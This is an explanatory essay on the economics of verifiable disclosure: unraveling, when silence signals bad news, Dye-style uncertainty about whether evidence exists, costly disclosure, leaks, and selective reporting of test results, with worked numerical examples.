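In the examples so far, every seller wants buyers to believe the same thing. Mathis gives a different example, in which a surgeon diagnoses a patient who must then authorise an operation. Both want more extensive surgery for a worse condition, but the surgeon prefers less surgery than the patient does in mild cases and more in severe ones.

Suppose the severity of a condition runs from 1 to 5, the patient wants surgery to match it, and the surgeon and patient agree on how much surgery is right at 3. If the surgeon won't share the diagnosis, the patient can assume the severity is 3 and authorise a moderate operation. A surgeon who has found a mild case would think that too much surgery, and one who has found a severe case would think it too little, so both prefer to show the results. Silence here therefore means a middling condition rather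 than the worst one. Being sceptical means believing what the silent party would least like you to believe, so you need to know what that party wants.

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, proved that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome in a broad class of such cases. According to Mathis's summary of their conditions, both sides must want a stronger response when the underlying state is higher. The difference between what they want must also either always run in the same direction, as when a surgeon always wants to do more than the patient wants, or reverse as it does in the example.

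*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a more general test. Call each possible state of the informed party's evidence a *type*, and draw an arrow from each type to every other type it would like observers to mistake it for. A group's *worst-case type* is one that no other type in the group wants to pass for. In the five-level example, all the arrows point up the scale, so level 1 is the worst-case type and observers can safely attribute silence to it. Every possible group of types has a worst-case type if and only if the arrows never form a cycle. If there is no cycle, and each type has a message that rules out every type that would like to pass for it, full disclosure is an equilibrium. "At least 4" is enough for level 4 because only lower levels want to pass for it.

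Unraveling can fail completely when types form a cycle, each wanting to be mistaken for the next. Suppose a new employee is good at either sales or accounting, can prove which, and would rather work in the other department. The employer wants to put her where she is good. If the employer sends silent employees to sales, one who is good at accounting gets what she wants by saying nothing. If it sends them to accounting, one who is good at sales does. If it tosses a coin, both types still do better by staying silent, because disclosure would certainly put them in the department they don't want. At least one type always gains from silence, so full disclosure can't be an equilibrium, even though the evidence is free, verifiable and known to exist.

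The arrows can also be used when several people have evidence. Hagenbach and colleagues apply them to a committee that debates a proposal before voting, where members and expert witnesses can prove what they know. Full disclosure is an equilibrium under either majority or unanimity rule, as long as evidence that makes the proposal better for one voter doesn't make it worse for another, though there may be other equilibria.

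### When it pays to stay unknown

A buyer who proves the most she would pay for something lets the seller charge her that much. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study cases like this, in which the informed party never strictly gains by revealing everything. The pool doesn't have to unravel in these cases because, unlike in the five-level example, there may be nobody in it who wants to leave.

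Suppose a good is worth anything from £0 to £100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely, and that it costs the seller nothing. The buyer can prove any true statement about her value, and the seller then names a price that she can take or leave. This game has at least three equilibria:

| What the buyer does | What the seller charges | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
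| Stays silent | £50 | £12.50 | £25 |
| Proves her exact value | That value | £0 | £50 |
| Proves only that her value lies in a range: £50 to £100, £25 to £50, £12.50 to £25, and so on | The bottom of the range | £16.67 | £33.33 |

In all three equilibria, the seller responds to any unexpected message by assuming that the buyer is as keen as the message allows and charging accordingly. This is ordinary scepticism, since the buyer least wants the seller to think she is keen. It supports full disclosure in the second equilibrium. In the first, it supports total silence, because a buyer who speaks up would face a price that takes away her whole gain. Since every buyer there is silent, silence reveals nothing about her. In the third, both sides do better than under silence, because the seller can offer lower prices to buyers who prove that they wouldn't pay £50.

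Ali and colleagues prove that this variety is typical. Suppose the buyer could commit, before learning her value, to any rule for what the seller will find out. For every such rule, some equilibrium of the plain disclosure game gives the buyer and seller at least approximately the same average payoffs. The proof assumes that the informed party never strictly gains from full revelation, that every message has a worst-case type, and that the seller's decision problem has some smoothness. The authors find counterexamples when any of these assumptions fails.

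Ali and colleagues apply the result to insurance, where a customer who reveals her exact risk to a monopoly insurer gets a contract that leaves her no better off than having no contract. In 2008, the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers who could disclose their results would end up having to. According to Ali and colleagues, that might happen, but under the same rules the freedom to disclose might instead make customers better off.

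### Choosing among equilibria

If the same game can end in silence or in full disclosure, an observer who sees someone keep quiet needs to know which equilibrium is being played. Many economists have picked the equilibrium that is best for the observer, usually the one with the most disclosure. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) argue in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that this choice can depend on implausible beliefs about silence.

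In their example, a centrist politician running for re-election learns whether the country needs left-wing or right-wing policies. The two are equally likely, and the politician can prove which it is or say nothing. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing a challenger whose politics match the country's needs, 0 from electing the wrong challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. A voter who learns the truth elects the matching challenger, but a voter who learns nothing expects only 0.5 from either challenger and keeps the incumbent.

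Staying silent is therefore an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the voter always learns the truth, because the voter is at least 90% sure that a silent incumbent is hiding one particular answer, such as that the country needs left-wing policies. Silence would then elect the left-wing challenger, so the incumbent has nothing to lose by revealing everything. The incumbent's motives don't justify the voter's belief, since the incumbent has the same reason to hide either answer.

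Gieczewski and Titova test an equilibrium by asking whether some group of types could announce a joint change of behaviour that would benefit all of them if observers believed it, and that no type outside the group would be both willing and able to copy. If no group could, the equilibrium is *coalition-proof*. The incumbent could announce that any incumbent does better by revealing nothing, whatever the answer, so voters should learn nothing from the silence. Both types gain if voters accept this, so the revealing equilibrium fails the test and only the silent one passes.

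The same speech wouldn't work in the five-level example. Sellers at levels 1 and 2 would want buyers to treat silence as average, but buyers know that sellers at levels 4 and 5 would refuse to stay silent. More generally, a party's claim that it never comments as a matter of policy is believable to the extent that a party with good evidence would also want to keep quiet.

Silence can even be damning about one thing and innocent about another. In Gieczewski and Titova's second example, the informed party has high or low quality, and also has an irrelevant trait, A or B, which it is better off keeping hidden. The payoffs are:

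| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone reveals everything** | −1 | −2 |
| **Everyone stays silent** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **High types prove their quality but hide the trait** | 1 | 0 |

With the right beliefs about unexpected messages, both full disclosure and total silence can be equilibria. Only the third outcome is coalition-proof, because the high types can always announce it and the low types can't produce the proof. An observer should then infer low quality from silence about quality, but nothing from silence about the trait. The informed party would do better on average if everyone stayed silent (0.71 against 0.5), so requiring coalition-proofness doesn't simply favour the informed side.

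Gieczewski and Titova find the equilibria that pass by building them from the top down. They look for the group of types that can secure the highest payoff using evidence nobody else can produce, set that group aside, and repeat the search among the remaining types, without letting a later group earn more than an earlier one. In the five-level example, this picks out level 5, then level 4, and so on down, which reproduces unraveling. Bertomeu's *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale* had proposed a similar procedure, but in that version everyone who can make the chosen report does so, whereas Gieczewski and Titova let a group use several messages.

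The test assumes that every type wants the same response from the observer, so it doesn't apply to the buyer facing a monopolist. She gains from a price of £40 if the item is worth £60 to her, but not if it is worth £30. Some games also have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Gieczewski and Titova give an example with three types in which every equilibrium is vulnerable to some announcement of this kind. A coalition-proof equilibrium always exists when there are two types, or when the informed party's payoff from being in a mixed group always lies between the payoffs from the groups that make it up. The second condition holds when buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, because a mixed group's average quality lies between the averages of its parts.

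## What if observers do not know whether the evidence exists?

Unraveling then stops partway. In a variation on the five-level example, only half of all sellers have a certificate, and those without one can't prove they lack it. If every seller with a certificate showed it, buyers would conclude that silent sellers had none and would offer them £3, the average for all products. Sellers with a level-1 or level-2 certificate would then do better to hide it. Once they do, the average quality among silent sellers falls to about 2.57, so a level-3 seller with a certificate shows it, a level-2 seller still hides it, and nobody gains by changing.

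Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Releasing it does the firm no harm, so the unraveling theorem implies that they should release all of it. Dye's explanation was that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea, and economists now usually treat the two papers as one model.

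### Finding the threshold

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A party has evidence of its exact quality with probability *p* (the *e* in the formula for the likelihood ratio of silence), whatever that quality is. Every party wants observers to rate it as highly as possible, and observers rate a silent party at the average quality of all silent parties.

Observers give every silent party the same rating, whatever evidence it may be hiding. A party with evidence therefore discloses it if the party's quality is above that rating and conceals it if the party's quality is below. A party at the disclosure threshold, *t*, is indifferent between the two, so *t* must equal the rating for silence, which is the average quality of all silent parties.

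Parties with nothing to show make up 1 − *p* of the population and have an average quality of ½. Concealers make up *pt*, and since their quality runs evenly from 0 to *t*, it averages *t*/2. So:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [1 − *p* + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to:

**_t_ = √(1 − _p_) / (1 + √(1 − _p_))**

Substituting this value into the denominator gives a total probability of silence of √(1 − *p*). Dividing *pt* by that probability gives the share of the silent who are concealing evidence, 1 − √(1 − *p*).

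| Probability that the party has evidence (*p*) | Threshold, and average quality of the silent (*t*) | Probability of silence | Share of the silent who are concealing | Chance that a silent party's quality is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 87% | 13% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
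| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 99.5% |

Even a small doubt about whether the evidence exists lets a surprising number of parties withhold it. Out of 1,000 parties with *p* = 0.99, only ten have no evidence, yet about 90 of the others withhold theirs and cannot be told apart from those ten. The threshold shrinks roughly with the square root of the doubt, so reducing the doubt a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, lowers the threshold only about ninefold. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold goes to zero and full unraveling returns, but the threshold gets close to zero only when observers are very nearly certain that the evidence exists.

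The earlier calculation of the likelihood ratio of silence assumed a value for *h*, the probability of hiding a bad result, but this model determines *h*. If "bad" means below 0.5, a party with bad evidence hides it 83% of the time when *p* is 0.5, but only 18% of the time when *p* is 0.99, because observers treat silence more harshly. The ratio still rises from 1.8 to 19, because parties with good evidence never stay silent, and at *p* = 0.99 almost all silent parties are hiding bad evidence.

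### What to believe about the silent

The right rating for a silent party is *t*, not zero. The two are close when *p* = 0.99, but far apart when the party is equally likely to have evidence or not (*p* = 0.5). A silent party is then worth 0.41 on average, compared with 0.5 for the whole population, so an observer who assumed the worst would be much further off than one who ignored the silence.

The average quality of silent parties can also mislead. At *p* = 0.99, nine in ten of them have a quality below 0.09, while the tenth could be anywhere on the scale and is, on average, ordinary. An observer setting a price needs only the average, but one deciding whether to accuse a silent party of concealment should consider that about 90% are concealing evidence and 10% have none to disclose.

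Those with nothing to show pay for the concealment. At *p* = 0.5, observers underrate each of them by about 0.09 and overrate each concealer by about 0.21 on average. There are fewer concealers, so the two errors cancel out. Jung and Kwon's general equation for the threshold expresses this balance:

(1 − *p*)(*μ* − *t*) = *p* × (the area under *F* up to *t*)

Here *μ* is the average quality of all parties, and *F* gives the proportion of parties below each level of quality. The left side is the total amount by which observers underrate parties with nothing to show, and the right side is the total by which they overrate concealers. At *p* = 0.99, parties with nothing to show have an average quality of 0.5, but observers rate them 0.41 lower.

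The equation has only one solution. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a short proof without algebra. If there were two equilibria, the one with the higher rating for silence would leave every silent party better off and nobody worse off, so the average rating would be higher. This is impossible because ratings must average out to the true average quality in both equilibria. Unlike the centrist politician's voters, an observer in this model therefore doesn't have to wonder which equilibrium is being played.

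Mistakes about the silent party's strategy also don't matter much. Smith notes that the equilibrium rating is the lowest that the average quality of the silent can be under any disclosure policy, which economists call the minimum principle. Hiding evidence that is worse than the silent average lowers that average, and hiding better evidence raises it. The average is therefore lowest when the parties that hide are exactly those below it, as happens in equilibrium. At *p* = 0.5, the silent would average 0.43 if only parties below 0.2 hid their evidence, and a little over 0.42 if everyone below 0.6 did. The equilibrium rating is 0.41, and an observer who rates the silent any lower is mistaken, provided that *p* is right and that having evidence is unrelated to quality.

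Those are strong conditions. Errors in *p*, which violate the first, matter most when *p* is close to 1. An observer who takes *p* to be 0.5 when it is 0.25 gets a threshold of 0.41 instead of 0.46, a small difference. One who takes *p* to be 0.999 when it is 0.99 rates a silent party at 0.03 instead of 0.09, a third of the correct value. The second condition can easily fail when a party chooses whether to gather evidence.

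The scale of the quantity doesn't affect how often parties disclose. If test scores run evenly from 40 to 80, the threshold at *p* = 0.5 is still 41% of the way up, at about 57. Smith proves that the average and spread of a normal distribution don't affect how often parties disclose either. With a wider spread, fewer parties are above any given cutoff below the average, but the hidden results are also worse, which lowers the rating for silence. The two effects cancel exactly. So the model gives no reason to expect firms known to be profitable to disclose more often than others, although some empirical researchers have argued that they do.

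### Why ignorance is hard to prove

A party with a good result can show it, but a party with no result cannot prove that it has none. It can say that it never ran the test, but a party that ran the test and failed can say the same. It can open its files, but observers have to trust that the files are complete. In the language of types and arrows, a party with bad evidence wants to pass for one with none, and the party with none has no message that rules out its having bad evidence.

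According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling fails in several models because observers don't know how much evidence a party has and the party can't prove that it has no more. For example, a trader with poor returns can present a shorter record if nobody knows how long he has been trading.

Letting the party make vague statements doesn't produce full disclosure either. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) allows any statement that can't later prove false, such as "earnings will be above 90 cents a share". It shows that full disclosure is never an equilibrium under second-order uncertainty, which means that the observer is unsure what the party knows.

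What stays hidden depends on what the party wants. If a manager only wants a high share price, the worst news stays hidden, as in the table. If the manager's interests are close to the investors', Hummel and colleagues predict the reverse, with the firm disclosing extremely bad news and withholding moderately bad news. In the earlier example, a patient who hears nothing, and thinks the surgeon may not have a diagnosis yet, authorises a moderate operation. A surgeon who has found a grave condition will speak up to change that decision, but one who has found something only slightly off the average may accept it and say nothing. So when a party shares the observer's aims, silence suggests that there is nothing dramatic to report. Hummel and colleagues offer this as a prediction that still needs testing.

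Sometimes a party has no reason to hide evidence, good or bad, even when observers do not know whether it has any. Gao and Lu (2024), in *A Theory of Investors' Disclosure*, consider an outside investor who finds, say, that customers of a coffee chain are buying fewer items per order. The investor can bet on the share price rising or falling before publishing. If the investor stays silent, the price does not move and the bet earns nothing, so the investor always publishes this first piece of evidence, even though nobody else knew it existed. The investor may still withhold a second piece that would only soften the effect of the first. Concealment in the Dye model therefore depends on the party being able to gain from price moves in only one direction.

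On the other hand, Smith points out that the "nothing to show" group can include managers who have evidence but don't care about the share price, or who have no credible way of conveying it. Any innocent explanation for silence protects the concealer if observers can't rule it out, so 1 − *p* should include all such explanations.

How well the model fits therefore depends on how plausible such explanations are. Smith thinks it suits pharmaceutical firms, whose clinical trials produce verifiable results at times investors can't predict. He is more doubtful about earnings forecasts, because it's hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. The excuse also becomes less plausible over time. Jiang observes in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, that a firm is more likely to have the information as its earnings announcement approaches, so it becomes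 more likely to release bad news. For example, a firm with a result of 0.3 hides it at *p* = 0.5 but discloses it at *p* = 0.9.

### When outsiders learn that the evidence exists

In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, the taser's log was independent evidence about whether a first video existed. If such evidence proves that a silent party has something to disclose, observers can no longer attribute the silence to a lack of evidence. Only parties who are concealing evidence remain in the pool, and unraveling resumes from where it had stopped.

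One might expect the mere risk of exposure to make parties more open. Dye found in a 1998 paper that it does, if some investors can tell when a manager has information. But Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, showed that the result flips if those investors also learn what the information is. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022), in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, combine both possibilities in a model of leaks. Applied to the row of the table where *p* is 0.5, with a 50% chance that any withheld result leaks, their model gives these numbers:

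| | Disclosure threshold | Rating of a silent party if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **No leaks** | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| **Leaks reveal only that the evidence exists** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Leaks reveal the result as well** | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Suppose a party has a result of 0.35. If a leak reveals only that it has a result, observers treat it like every other concealer and rate it at 0.15, half the threshold, so it has a good reason to disclose first. If the leak also reveals the result, observers rate the party at 0.35, the same as if it had disclosed, so it loses nothing by staying silent and risking the leak.

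Both kinds of leak also make silence look better when nothing leaks. A hidden result would have had a 50% chance of leaking, so the absence of a leak is some evidence that no result exists. This encourages concealment, and leaks that reveal the result don't offset it, because they give parties no reason to fear being underrated. When both kinds of leak can occur, more frequent leaks can first reduce disclosure and then increase it. In one of Ebert and colleagues' examples, where *p* is 0.8 and nine leaks in ten reveal the result, parties disclose least when the chance of a leak is 72%.

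These thresholds assume that the party cares only about its rating right after the leak. If it can wait and respond, it will disclose once exposed and be rated on its actual result, so an exposed party with a result of 0.35 is not left with a rating of 0.15. A patient party therefore behaves as if every leak revealed the result, and its threshold is 0.45. Ebert and colleagues conclude that managers who worry about short-term prices are more forthcoming in this respect.

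Observers can learn more even when parties voluntarily disclose less. In the last row of the table, parties choose to hide 45% of existing results instead of 41%, but half of the hidden results leak, so only about 22% stay hidden. Someone who counted only voluntary disclosures would wrongly think that transparency had got worse.

Ebert and colleagues use Apple's iPhone 12 as one example. In early 2020, leaks suggested that production was running late. Apple said nothing official, people speculated about a delay of several months, and the share price dropped considerably. In July, the company's chief financial officer announced a delay of a few weeks.

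Jung and Kwon had described this pattern in 1988. When investors learn bad news from elsewhere, managers may release information showing that things aren't as bad as feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so parties with evidence hide it if their quality is below 0.41, and outsiders then learn that a silent party's quality is at most 0.3. The odds that the party has evidence are still even, because every party in the remaining range had stayed silent whether it had evidence or not. The new threshold is 41% of 0.3, or about 0.12. Parties with evidence and quality between 0.12 and 0.3 now disclose their evidence, while those below 0.12 still claim to have none.

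Uncertainty about whether a firm has anything to disclose may explain why bad corporate news tends to arrive in clusters and good news doesn't. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* summarises a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which firms expect public news about the market that bears on their own value. Firms with bad information claim to have nothing to report yet, until bad public news would push their share price lower if they stayed silent than if they disclosed. Before the public news arrives, even a firm with fairly good information may wait, because it can't take back a disclosure and the public news might raise its price by more. It can happen that no firm discloses anything shortly before the public news. Silence shortly before a scheduled outside announcement is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than the same silence at another time.

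Rumours complicate matters because they may be false. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, study news that can be accurate only if the manager has information, as with a leaked trial result. Suppose managers disclosed every result above a fixed threshold. If a manager stayed silent and a rumour put the firm just above the threshold, investors would know the rumour was false, because a manager with that result would have disclosed it. A false rumour makes it more likely that the manager has no information, so the firm's price would rise. But then a manager whose result really was just above the threshold would do better to stay silent and hope for an accurate rumour, which investors would take to be false.

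So a single threshold can't be an equilibrium. Managers always hide results below one level and always disclose those above a higher one. Between the two levels they sometimes disclose, and do so more often when the result is better. Even the lower level is above the Dye threshold, so rumours of this kind lead managers to hide more.

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, supposes that an investigator sometimes discovers after the sale that the seller withheld information, and that the seller must then pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range, higher damages lead to *less* disclosure. Buyers pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing because they know they may get compensation, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. If investigators catch half of all concealers, and each pays damages equal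 to the buyer's overpayment, the disclosure threshold in the *p* = 0.5 example rises from 0.41 to 0.45.

This perverse effect occurs only while the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment, so that concealment is still profitable. It also depends on the buyer receiving the damages. If the seller paid the same sum to the state, buyers wouldn't pay extra when the seller stays silent, and the threshold would stay at 0.41.

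### One model for doubt and cost

The two classic explanations for why unraveling fails are doubt about whether the informed party has evidence and the cost of disclosing it. Bertomeu and colleagues show that both are cases of a single model, in which the cost of disclosure is random and known only to the informed party. If the cost is the same for everyone, the result is the standard model of costly disclosure. If it is zero with probability *p* and infinite otherwise, the result is the Dye model, because having no evidence is equivalent to having evidence that is infinitely costly to disclose. The cost can also depend on quality, or be negative for a party that benefits from disclosing.

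A party in this model discloses if its quality minus its cost is at least as high as the rating for silence. The worst possible quality is set at zero. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if there is zero probability that quality minus cost is negative. The harshest belief observers can hold about a silent party is that its quality is zero. Under that belief, a party discloses if its quality minus its cost is at least zero. If the difference is negative, the party stays silent whatever observers believe.

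The Dye model fails the condition for every *p* below 1, since some parties face an infinite cost. But a positive cost doesn't always prevent unraveling. If disclosure uses up a quarter of the quality it reveals, every party keeps three quarters by disclosing, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If it uses up three quarters, full disclosure is still an equilibrium when observers rate silence at zero, but total silence is also an equilibrium. When everyone is silent, observers rate everyone at 0.5, and even the best party would keep only 0.25 by disclosing.

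Bertomeu and colleagues choose between such equilibria using a test much like the one that favoured the silent politician. The test always selects the equilibrium in which observers rate silence most highly, and so the one with the least disclosure. Full unraveling passes only when no equilibrium with concealment exists, so it is a much less natural prediction than the theorem alone suggests.

They also find that a party can prove it has no evidence by publicly burning money. Suppose a party with no evidence burns 0.5, the average quality, and observers respond by rating it at 0.5, which leaves it with nothing. A party hiding a result of 0.3 would also end up with nothing if it copied this, but it keeps 0.3 by disclosing. Only parties without evidence therefore burn the money, and observers learn everyone's position. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would settle on such an arrangement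 when silence leaves them better off.

The random-cost model also allows for firms volunteering bad news, which they often do and which the older models rule out. In the Dye model, firms never disclose a result below the threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues looked at 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies issued an earnings forecast, and compared the earnings that followed with what analysts had expected. The forecasts ranged widely on both sides of expectations and were only slightly favourable on average. The estimated cost of disclosure varied widely, and the estimates imply that it was negative for about a third of firms, which would have had a reason to disclose even without a better price.

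Silence in these data is only mildly bad news, lowering the best estimate of a company's earnings by about 0.11 standard deviations. In the fitted model, companies stayed silent about 70% of the time when earnings were one standard deviation below expectations and 62% of the time when they were one above, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.1. The true ratio is probably higher, because the comparison uses actual earnings, which managers could not perfectly foresee, rather than what they knew when they stayed silent.

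## What if disclosure is costly or only some results are shown?

A company may withhold evidence that everyone knows it has, because disclosing it can cost more than it brings in. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, modeled what happens when every disclosure has a cost. Unraveling still starts with the parties that have the most favorable evidence, but it stops when the next party would gain less from disclosing than it would cost.

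### A fixed cost

Take the same even spread of quality between 0 and 1, but let every party have evidence of its quality, and let showing it cost *c*. A party of quality *x* that discloses is left with *x* − *c*, while a silent party gets the average quality of all the silent parties. At the threshold, *T*, these are equal. The silent run evenly from 0 to *T*, so their average is *T*/2:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives **_T_ = 2_c_**

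If *c* is 0.1, every party with quality below 0.2 stays silent, and their average quality is 0.1. A party of quality 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying to disclose, so it stays silent and is rated 0.1.

| Cost (*c*) | Threshold (*T*) | Average quality of the silent | Share who stay silent | Average spent per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.08 |
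| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

Smith shows that, for any distribution of quality, nobody discloses if the cost of disclosure is at least the difference between the best possible quality and the average. In the table, that difference is 0.5.

Observers can use the model as a rough check on a party that says disclosure is too expensive. If firms are worth anything up to £10 million, and an audit that would prove a firm's value costs £50,000, then *c* is 0.005. Only firms worth less than £100,000 should find the audit not worth paying for, so a firm that gives this excuse should be in the bottom 1%. Observers can draw a much firmer conclusion here than when they doubt that the evidence exists.

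The parties as a group gain nothing by spending on disclosure. Their ratings average 0.5 whatever anyone reveals, so when disclosure costs 0.1, they end up with 0.42 on average. Smith points out that a firm would do better to commit in advance to never disclosing. But unless that commitment were binding, a firm that turned out to have a quality of 0.9 would want to break it.

### Which costs, and who bears them

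The most obvious cost of disclosure is paying an auditor or laboratory for proof. Disclosure can also reveal a trade secret, making the firm's loss partly a competitor's gain. It can create a security risk, as when a bank publishes the weak points of its vault. It can also create legal risk, because a published safety test may be used in a lawsuit, although investors can also sue a company for withholding bad news.

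Smith lists several settings in which managers plainly have the information, so cost explains their silence better than ignorance does. Firms black out parts of contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Some withhold the results of individual divisions, which their own accounts must show them. On calls with investors, managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, locations or dates. Researchers who studied the division figures attributed some of the secrecy to competition and some to conflicts between managers and shareholders. A manager who is hiding a badly run division can also cite competition as the reason.

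The kind of cost affects what observers can infer from silence. Disclosure creates legal risk mostly when the evidence is bad, so that risk gives observers no reason to think better of those who stay silent. Protecting trade secrets can give them a reason, because competitors often most want to know about the most successful product.

In the five-level example, where buyers pay £1 for each level of quality they expect, suppose that showing a level-5 certificate attracts a competitor who costs the seller £3, leaving £2. Levels 3 and 4 show their certificates, while levels 1, 2 and 5 stay silent and sell for their average of £2.67. No seller gains by changing, provided that a one-in-three chance of finding a level-5 product isn't enough to attract the competitor. Wagenhofer (1990), whose work Smith summarises, found equilibria of this sort, in which firms disclose only moderate news. But if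 the competitor is going to enter anyway, the level-5 seller shows the certificate, because silence no longer keeps the competitor out.

Evidence can also be too old to be worth certifying. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) considers people who each hold an accurate but possibly outdated reading of something that changes, such as a borrower's creditworthiness. They can pay to prove how recent the reading is without revealing its value. When the quantity tends to drift back towards a long-run average, a buyer learns little more from a very old reading than from that average, and a slightly older reading would be hardly any less useful.

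In one of their examples, a current reading is worth 1 more than no reading at all, and its value falls by 36% each period. After five periods it is worth 0.11, and after six, 0.07. If certification costs 0.1, nobody certifies a reading more than five periods old. Shrestha and colleagues prove that any positive cost leaves sufficiently old information uncertified. The proof relies on the quantity drifting back to its average. If the quantity followed a random walk instead, each extra period would reduce accuracy by the same amount, and old readings would not become almost interchangeable.

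When readings are updated more often, more holders certify, but the maximum age of certified readings falls. If holders have a 10% chance of a new reading each period, 41% certify, and the oldest certified readings are four periods old. If the chance is 50%, the cutoff falls to two or three periods, but about 90% certify because most have a recent reading. An undated reading is therefore probably old, but the missing date doesn't indicate whether the reading was good or bad.

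### Showing only the passes

A party with several pieces of evidence can show the favourable ones and keep back the rest. Shin (2003) studied firms with many projects, each of which may succeed or fail. In *Not Only What but also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) call the firm's strategy in his model "sanitization" because the firm discloses only the good news. Dziuda (2011) studied an expert who chooses which evidence to pass on. In such models, as with the trader who presents a shortened record, the audience doesn't know how much evidence there is.

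Here is the smallest case. A manufacturer always runs one test on a product, and runs a second with probability *q*. It publishes passes and hides failures. Buyers see one pass, with no indication of which test it came from. If the product passes each test with probability *r*, a single published pass can come about in two ways:

- The manufacturer ran one test and the product passed, which has probability (1 − *q*)*r*.
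- The manufacturer ran both and the product passed exactly one, which has probability 2*qr*(1 − *r*), because either test could be the one it failed.

The chance of a hidden failure is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

**2*q*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q* + 2*q*(1 − *r*))**

If products pass half the time, the probability that a lone pass hides a failure is *q*. If they pass 90% of the time and *q* is one half, the probability is one sixth. A lone pass therefore deserves more suspicion when the tests are harder to pass.

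Knowing which test a published pass came from would help buyers. When *q* and *r* are both one half, if the manufacturer publishes only a pass on the standard test, there is a one-third chance that it is hiding a failure on the optional test. If it publishes only a pass on the optional test, it is certainly hiding a failure, because it always runs the standard test and would have published a pass.

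Selective reporting can make a genuine pass nearly uninformative. Suppose good products pass each test 90% of the time, bad ones pass 50% of the time, and *q* is one half. Taken at face value, a pass is 1.8 times as likely from a good product as from a bad one, which raises an even prior to 64%. But the probability of exactly one published pass is 54% for a good product and 50% for a bad one, a ratio of only 1.08, which raises the prior to just 52%. Readers face the same problem when an AI developer chooses which of its test results to publish.

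Running more tests makes this worse. A product with a 50% chance of passing each test has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five. Showing only the passes no longer misleads buyers once they know how many tests were run, because they can then count the missing results.

### Early results and later suspicions

In a model by Guttman and colleagues, a manager may learn up to two results over two periods and can publish either, both or neither. If two firms have each published one result of the same value, one early and one late, investors should end up valuing the late publisher at least as highly, even though publishing a result immediately seems more candid than waiting.

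The reason is what each firm could still be hiding. Either firm's hidden result, if it has one, must be too low to be worth publishing at the end. But the late publisher may have known its hidden result from the start and learned the published one only later. In that case, it could have published the hidden result alone in the first period and didn't, so that result must also have been too low to publish then.

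This extra restriction helps the late publisher. It excludes results that the firm would have published early but would hide now. The firm would hide them now only if they were below the average that investors currently assume for an unseen second result. Excluding them therefore raises that average, mostly by making it more likely that no second result exists.

The effect can be small. In the earlier model with free disclosure, where half of all parties have evidence, silent parties average 0.414. If observers could rule out hidden results between 0.3 and the threshold, the average of the remaining silent parties would rise only to 0.419. Guttman and colleagues also find that a lone early result never looks better as time passes and usually looks worse, because observers find it harder to believe that the firm has no second result.

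Follow-up tests create a related problem for a company whose first test was public and honest. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites the painkiller Vioxx. Trials run after the drug was already on sale tied it to heart trouble, and its maker, Merck, was slow to publish the data. Doctors who remember such cases may wonder what a company has found since its last announcement.

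Their main example can be adapted to a new drug that has a one-in-six chance of being good. Doctors prescribe it widely if they think the chance is above two thirds, cautiously if it is at least one third, and otherwise not at all. The company earns 3 from wide prescribing, 2 from cautious prescribing and 0 from none. It publicly commits to a trial that all good drugs and 40% of bad ones pass. A pass raises the chance that the drug is good to one third, just enough for cautious prescribing. Half of all drugs pass, so the company earns 1 on average. A trial that always revealed whether the drug was good would earn it only 0.5 on average.

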